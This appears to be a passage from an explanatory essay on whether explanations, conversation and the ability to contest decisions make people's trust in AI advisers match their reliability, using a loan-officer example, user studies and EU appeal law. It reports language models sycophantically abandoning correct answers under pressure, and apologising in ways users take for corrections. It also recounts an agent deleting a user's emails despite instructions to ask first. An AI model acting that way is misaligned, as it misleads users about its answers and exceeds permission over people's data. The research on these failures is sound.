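| Prediction only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 90% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Conversation prompting evaluation | 64% | 85% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 87% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

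Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. People with the language-model assistant relied on the AI more, but less accurately, than people who saw only the prediction. Their answers matched the AI's advice about 11 percentage points more often when the advice was right and about 23 points more often when it was wrong.

These figures are rough because each person saw only three wrong predictions. The researchers also added the language-model assistant group later, outside their preregistered plan. Its RSR was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but not significantly different from the scripted-conversation group's. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that free conversation is worse than a menu of questions.

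The extra time did little to improve understanding, which the researchers measured by comparing the three features each participant thought most important with SHAP's ranking. Participants with the language-model assistant did significantly worse than every other group that had explanations. SHAP is an imperfect benchmark, but they might have been expected to do better after an hour with an assistant that could show them SHAP's results. They probably spent some of that hour waiting, since the assistant made about 13 calls to a language model for each loan.

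The paper's abstract is more favourable to conversation than its results are. According to the abstract, conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the hypothesis tests showed no significant difference between the two on either measure. Trust differed on only one of three scales, which covered how understandable and predictable the system seemed. On that scale, both the dashboard and the scripted conversations scored higher than no explanation but did not differ significantly from each other.

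The best result for conversation came from the scripted version, which had the highest RAIR and was the only interface to improve significantly on the prediction alone. People who used it accepted more good advice, but also more bad advice.

### How a conversation can persuade

Someone who dislikes a printed explanation can ignore it, but a conversational system can respond to each objection. Suppose the officer doubts an applicant because his income is irregular. The assistant mentions his savings, and when she points out that they are recent, it mentions his clean credit history. Everything it tells her may be true even if its recommendation is wrong.

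He and colleagues measured how often people gave up their first decision when the AI disagreed. People did so 31% of the time when they saw only the AI's prediction, and 57% or 58% of the time with each of the four explanation interfaces. They changed their decisions no more often with the language-model assistant than with the dashboard, but they kept fewer of their initially correct answers. This is good evidence that explanations persuade people, but not that conversation persuades them more often than a dashboard.

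The researchers suggest that the interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding. Their evidence is that people who felt they understood the system, or trusted it more, also tended to over-rely on it. But as in the car-price experiment, over-relying on the system could instead have led people to trust it more or feel they understood it.

Fluent language models may be more persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that follow-up questions, expressions of empathy, citations and a confident tone make a model seem more competent, whether or not its answer is right. They also worry about models that agree too readily, because agreement reinforces what a user already believes.

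### When the AI gives in

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users whether or not they are right. If the officer questions a correct recommendation and the model withdraws it, her question has made the advice worse. If the model would have withdrawn any recommendation she questioned, the withdrawal is no evidence that this one was wrong.

Models differ widely in how often they give in to a user who wrongly insists there is a mistake. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as tutors on 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses. A simulated student presented correct work and insisted that it contained a mistake. On problems the models had solved themselves, they rejected the correct work 1.6% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. But when the student presented flawed work and asked whether it was right, every model found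 at least 90% of the errors.

The student also claimed that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the work. These claims were false evidence, not just insistence, so some models may have given weight to the textbook rather than flattered the student. The researchers also did not ask the models a neutral question about correct work, so they cannot tell how many rejections the pressure caused.

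A challenge can also improve an answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For one model, Qwen3-4B, the results on 1,000 questions work out as follows:

| First answer | Number | Right after the challenge | Wrong after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 660 | 570 | 90 |
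| Wrong | 340 | 147 | 193 |

The challenge raised accuracy from 66% to about 72%, because the model repaired more answers than it spoiled. In general,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. Here *c* is 43% and *k* is 14%, so a challenge helps only if the model starts below about 76%. A model that was right 90% of the time and had the same two rates would fall to 82%. The better the model, the more an empty "Are you sure?" puts at risk.

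The table also indicates how much a user can learn by asking. If this model kept its answer, the chance that the answer was right rose from 66% to at least 75%. If it switched, the new answer was right at most 62% of the time. So a firm reply is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The benefit depended on letting the model reason. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turn right answers into wrong ones without correcting those that were already wrong, so the benefit may not appear in every model or set-up.

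### Objections, apologies and evidence

How users phrase an objection also affects the model's answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), small open-weight models adopted the user's view 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named an alternative answer than when it did not. An officer who wants an unbiased second opinion should therefore ask the model to recheck the file without mentioning that she would have refused the loan.

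Headline rates of sycophancy can also mislead. SycEval, a widely used test, found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but according to *PARROT* (2025), most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which an officer would usually welcome.

A model's tone is a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. One of the models in Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models apologize without changing their claims, and points out that users may take the apology for a correction. The officer might wrongly believe that a polite reply means the model has reconsidered the file.

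If developers trained a model never to change its answer, it would reject good objections too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that conflicted with their own. Half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from the source described as trustworthy, even though these had better support.

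Telling a model not to defer to the user had a similar side effect, making it less responsive to reliable sources too. Telling models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that they were mainly giving too much weight to the user's claim as evidence, rather than trying to please. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise distinguishes giving in to pressure that comes with no evidence from changing an answer in response to evidence, and argues that curbing the first can make models worse at the second.

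Longer conversations add another difficulty. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user sent five messages to each of eight models, pressing for agreement while describing feelings and circumstances. The models tended to give way, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The researchers chose many of the scenarios because another model had failed on them, so the results do not show how often models respond in these ways in ordinary use.

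The useful test for the loan officer is whether the model changes its recommendation when she shows it a payslip but not when she only repeats herself. A test that only counts how often models change their answers under pressure cannot distinguish a model that responds only to evidence from one that ignores evidence too.

### Evidence for and against the user's own view

An AI system could avoid arguing for its own answer by not giving one. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that decision tools should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. If the officer were inclined to refuse a loan, such a tool would show her the evidence in the file for and against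 refusal, then do the same for approval.

When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would use at work, because people who tried designs that made them think harder liked them less. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when there is time to explore, so it is not meant for an officer who has to clear forty files by evening.

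Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. The researchers measured how strongly each feature supported a price band:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this band) ÷ P(feature | the other bands) ]

A positive weight counts for the band and a negative weight counts against it. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third saw the evidence for and against all three bands, also without a recommendation.

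| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Matched the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 82% |
| That evidence only | 54% | 59% |
| Evidence on every band | 53% | 76% |

People who saw evidence on every band matched the AI's answer over 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with a gap of under 10 points in the other groups. They also gave more probability to the correct band and took no longer. Hiding the recommendation was enough to reduce agreement with wrong predictions, but people who saw only one band's evidence often could not tell what it was evidence for, so they also failed to match many correct predictions.

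This is one of the better results for any alternative to recommendations, but it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, showing evidence on every band reduced people's agreement with the AI by about 7 points when it was right and about 21 points when it was wrong. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, recommendations would produce more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Evaluative AI could still be the better choice if the AI's errors were especially serious.

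A bank would also have to show how common each outcome is, because if few applicants default, someone whose file contains strong evidence for default may still be likely to repay. This was the case with the flagged applicants in the earlier example.

Evaluative AI also does not protect people when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

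In He and colleagues' loan experiment, the conversation that prompted evaluation drew on the same idea, but it did not improve trust or reliance significantly over the ordinary scripted conversation. It steered people back to their own reasons but still showed them the AI's prediction. Withholding the prediction seems to have done the most to reduce overreliance in the house-price experiment.

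## Does being able to correct or contest an AI build trust?

Spotting an AI system's mistake does little good if nobody can do anything about it. In experiments, people were much more willing to use an algorithm when they had even slight control over its outputs, but having to fix its mistakes sometimes lowered their opinion of it. Neither effect shows that people's trust better matched the algorithm's reliability.

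Being able to correct an AI can mean three different things:

- **Changing an output.** The loan officer overrides a recommendation to refuse an applicant. The system treats the next applicant exactly as before.
- **Changing the system's later behaviour.** She marks the recommendation as wrong, or says that seasonal income should count for less, and the system learns from this.
- **Appealing.** The applicant takes the refusal to a person with the power to reverse it.

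An applicant can win an appeal while the model continues to reject similar applicants. Even if an officer retrains the model, that may not help the people it has already rejected.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would keep using an algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most then chose between its forecasts and their own.

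Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
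| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

A change of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the model is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to want some control but not necessarily much.

In a third experiment, 818 people used the model for one round, saw how well they had done, and then chose a method for the next round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Having some control therefore seems to have improved their opinion of the model itself. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who adjusted the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3. Those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, about the same as the model alone (18.2).

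Control improved accuracy because this model was better than its users. Suppose people who choose the model are off by 18.2 percentiles and the rest by 24.5. If the share choosing the model rises from 47% to 68%, the average error falls from 21.5 to 20.2. But if the model were worse than its users and the two figures were swapped, the same rise would increase the average error from 21.2 to 22.5. The experiments show that control increases reliance, but not that it improves calibration, because they did not test whether people would be more cautious about adjusting a bad model.

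A tight limit is also a drawback when users have information the model lacks. If the officer has just heard that an applicant's employer is closing, moving the applicant's score by two points will not be enough.

### Teaching a classifier

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built an email sorter that people could change by editing its explanations, whereas adjusting a forecast leaves the algorithm unchanged. The sorter separated hockey messages from baseball messages and showed the words it used, with a bar for the importance of each. Users could add or delete words or drag the bars. The sorter was simple enough for the explanation to describe its actual calculation, so editing the explanation changed the sorter.

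The sorter started with ten labelled messages, and 77 people had 30 minutes to improve it. Forty of them saw explanations and could edit the words the sorter used, while the others saw no explanations and could only label messages. The researchers scored the sorters on F1, which penalises both wrongly sorted and missed messages and has a maximum of 1. The edited sorters scored 0.85 and the others 0.77. People who could edit had labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 for those who could only label. But when the researchers rebuilt the sorters from the labelled messages using every word, the label-only group's sorters scored higher (0.94 against 0.87).

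The editors also scored 52% higher on a test of how the sorter worked. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because only the editors had a list of important words in front of them. They rated their version as slightly more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 against 4.3, although a helpfulness rating does not measure trust.

### When correcting lowers trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) did measure trust. The researchers showed 153 people 90 photos on which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around faces, with mistakes on 18 of them. Everyone marked each photo as right or wrong. About half also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and believed that the system would learn from these corrections, though the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance.

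People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. This held whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember the mistakes more because correcting one takes longer than agreeing with a right answer.

The people who made corrections did more work than the others and, unlike them, believed that the system was learning. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in an experiment with 107 people, which reused some of the earlier data. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but they did not trust it significantly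 less. The abstract still reports lower trust, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Letting some participants edit its list of the five most important words had no detectable effect on trust. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% over the three rounds, but people thought it was improving, even if they had given it no feedback. With the photos, participants had thought a system with equally steady accuracy was getting worse.

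The researchers' explanation is that a face is either there or not, so drawing a box feels like correcting a faulty machine's mistakes. Choosing the most important words is partly a matter of opinion, they suggest, so editing them feels more like shaping the system. This is plausible, but the text system also gave reasons for its answers and the photo system did not, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

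### Why the results differ

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) helps to reconcile these findings. In each of two experiments, 180 people imagined sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball with help from a model, and reviewed 20 emails. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some could give no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the predictions, and others suggested words the model should use. Those who gave feedback knew the model would apply it only after the 20 emails.

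With a weak model, which was right on 15 of the 20 emails, explanations lowered trust and feedback raised it. Trust was lowest when people saw explanations but could not correct the model. Feedback raised trust about as much whether or not people saw explanations. With a strong model, which was right on 18, explanations had no clear overall effect. People trusted the strong model less when they were asked for important words but not shown the model's own than when they were neither asked for words nor shown any.

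People who suggested words to the weak model thought it was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, much like Honeycutt's participants. But feedback also raised their trust, probably because the researchers asked whether they would trust the model to sort emails in future, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performed reliably. Someone who has just fixed a dozen mistakes could reasonably think a system is poor now but will soon improve.

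This optimism had some basis. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback to the weak model, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 84% with corrected labels and 86% with suggested words. However, 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the model to correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Some believed that such programs improve just by running. A bank could therefore win its officers' trust with a "report an error" button even if it never used the reports to improve the model.

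The incentives also differed. Dietvorst's participants could earn more by improving a forecast, while Honeycutt's had to correct every mistake and gained nothing from it. An officer who can choose when to correct the system is in a better position than either group and might respond differently.

### Do language models remember corrections?

Users of a language model often cannot tell how long a correction will last. If the officer tells an assistant to average seasonal income over the year, her message stays in the conversation and the model processes it again before each reply, but the model itself does not change. The correction is gone in a new conversation unless the software has saved it as a note. The developer might also use it to train a later model, but the officer would have no easy way to find out.

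Corrections can fail within a conversation too. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had language models retry problems after targeted feedback from another model that had nearly complete answers. The models still failed to correct some of their mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found that performance fell by 39% on average when simulated users revealed a task's requirements over several messages instead of all at once. Models often made a wrong assumption early and did not recover. Newer models may do better on both tests.

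Agents that work for hours can also lose a user's corrections. When a session becomes too long for the model to process, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary that leaves them out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent that began deleting her emails although she had told it to ask first. She thought the summary had omitted her instruction.

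The officer can check whether a correction has lasted by opening a new session and submitting a similar file. An agreeable reply doesn't show this, because models sometimes apologise without changing their answers and sometimes accept corrections that are wrong. For anything important, a rule in ordinary software is safer than a message to the model. For example, if the bank's payment system blocks refunds above £50 that haven't been approved, the refund agent cannot issue one by mistake.

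### Apologies and promises after an error

An apology can restore trust before anyone has fixed the fault. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot that had already made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each repair trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not right after the mistake. These repairs could work even though participants had no evidence that the robot had become a better guide.

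Apologies and explanations work less well if the errors continue. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, explained, promised to improve or denied the mistake. None of these responses fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy, and denials were the least effective. This is reassuring, because a robot that keeps failing should not regain people's trust.

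People may still rely on a system that has done nothing to regain their trust. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In an emergency, people may have little time to consider a robot's record, or may assume it was built to guide evacuations.

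Research on people suggests how trust should recover. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, found that trust recovered after a consistent run of trustworthy behaviour, and recovered faster with a promise to change. Trust never fully recovered if the other person had also lied.

After the mistaken £1,200 refund, the bank could tell its staff that the fee tool now reports pounds and that a rerun of last month's refunds produced the right amount every time. This would be better than saying that the bank takes errors seriously, because staff could check these claims, and they would be false if the fault remained.

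### Rights to an explanation and an appeal

A refused applicant cannot adjust the model's output or retrain the model, so she depends on an appeal. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22 lets that person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

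The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this information must include in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the contract would have cost only €10 a month and that her credit score was good. The Court's reasoning goes roughly like this:

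1. People cannot effectively contest a decision that they do not understand.
2. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.
3. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough.
4. It may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

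The last point describes a counterfactual explanation. Companies also cannot refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. They have to take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, would therefore still apply to a bank whose officer makes the final decision but approves whatever the system recommends.

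Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions in which a person plays a larger part, provided that an organisation bases them on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring. Someone affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. It does not include a right to have the decision reversed, so an applicant seeking that would still need a complaints procedure, a regulator or a court.

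### What a refusal letter has to contain

Suppose a self-employed baker applies for an £8,000 loan. The bank's software imports only seven months of her statements and records the £14,000 in them as her annual income, when she earns £24,000. The model gives her 540 points, but she needs 580.

A letter saying that she "did not meet our lending criteria" would give her nothing to challenge. A list of feature attributions might show that income cost her 35 points, but she would probably assume that the bank had her income right. To appeal, she needs more specific information:

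| What she needs to know | What the letter could say | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The data the bank used | "Your annual income is £14,000, according to your bank statements." | Send a tax return showing £24,000 |
| How the data affected the result | "You scored 540 and needed 580. With an income of £24,000, you would have scored 610." | Show that the error decided the outcome |
| The role of the AI | "An officer saw your score but did not review your file." | Ask for a full review |
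| Who can reverse the decision | "A lending manager can approve your loan on appeal." | Send the evidence to that person |

The bank can produce all of this without fully explaining the model. It can find the score of 610 by correcting the income and running the model again, as long as it has kept her file and the model version. So the mathematical limits on post-hoc explanations matter less here than they would to someone trying to predict the model's decisions in general.

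Other appeals need different evidence. If the baker suspects discrimination, she cannot tell from her own letter whether similar applicants from another group got loans. A regulator or court would need to compare many decisions. If she accepts the figures but objects to a rule against irregular income, the bank has to justify the rule, which a more detailed account of her score would not do.

The manager also has to make a fresh judgment of the case. If he sees the score of 540 first and defers to it, as participants in many experiments deferred to wrong advice, he will only repeat the refusal. The bank could reduce this risk by sending him the corrected file without the original score.

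### Fairness without more trust

The baker's letter would probably lower her trust in the bank's system, and rightly so. Reversing her refusal would barely change the system's overall accuracy. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a year, one fewer mistake raises accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. A researcher who measured only trust and accuracy would find almost no benefit, even though the letter would have enabled her to get a loan she should have had.

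Irlenbusch recommends letting people contest decisions that allocate opportunities, and notes that resistance to AI can express a principled concern for agency or dignity rather than an irrational dislike of algorithms. On this view, the bank owes the baker an explanation because its decision affects her life, even if explanations don't increase the average applicant's trust.

A chance to object can also make a process seem fairer than it is. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human decision-making in which people trusted a process more if they could give their views, but less if the decision-makers ignored those views. An applicant who appeals a refusal usually cannot tell whether anyone read her appeal, so a form that nobody reads might still reassure her.

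The number of successful appeals gives some evidence about this. If the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 20 win, it has reversed 40% of the challenged decisions and 2% of all its refusals. Neither figure is the model's error rate, because the 950 who did not appeal may include people who never learned that the bank had their income wrong. The baker's successful appeal would give the bank a reason to look for these people and fix the import, since the same software may have cut short other applicants' statements.
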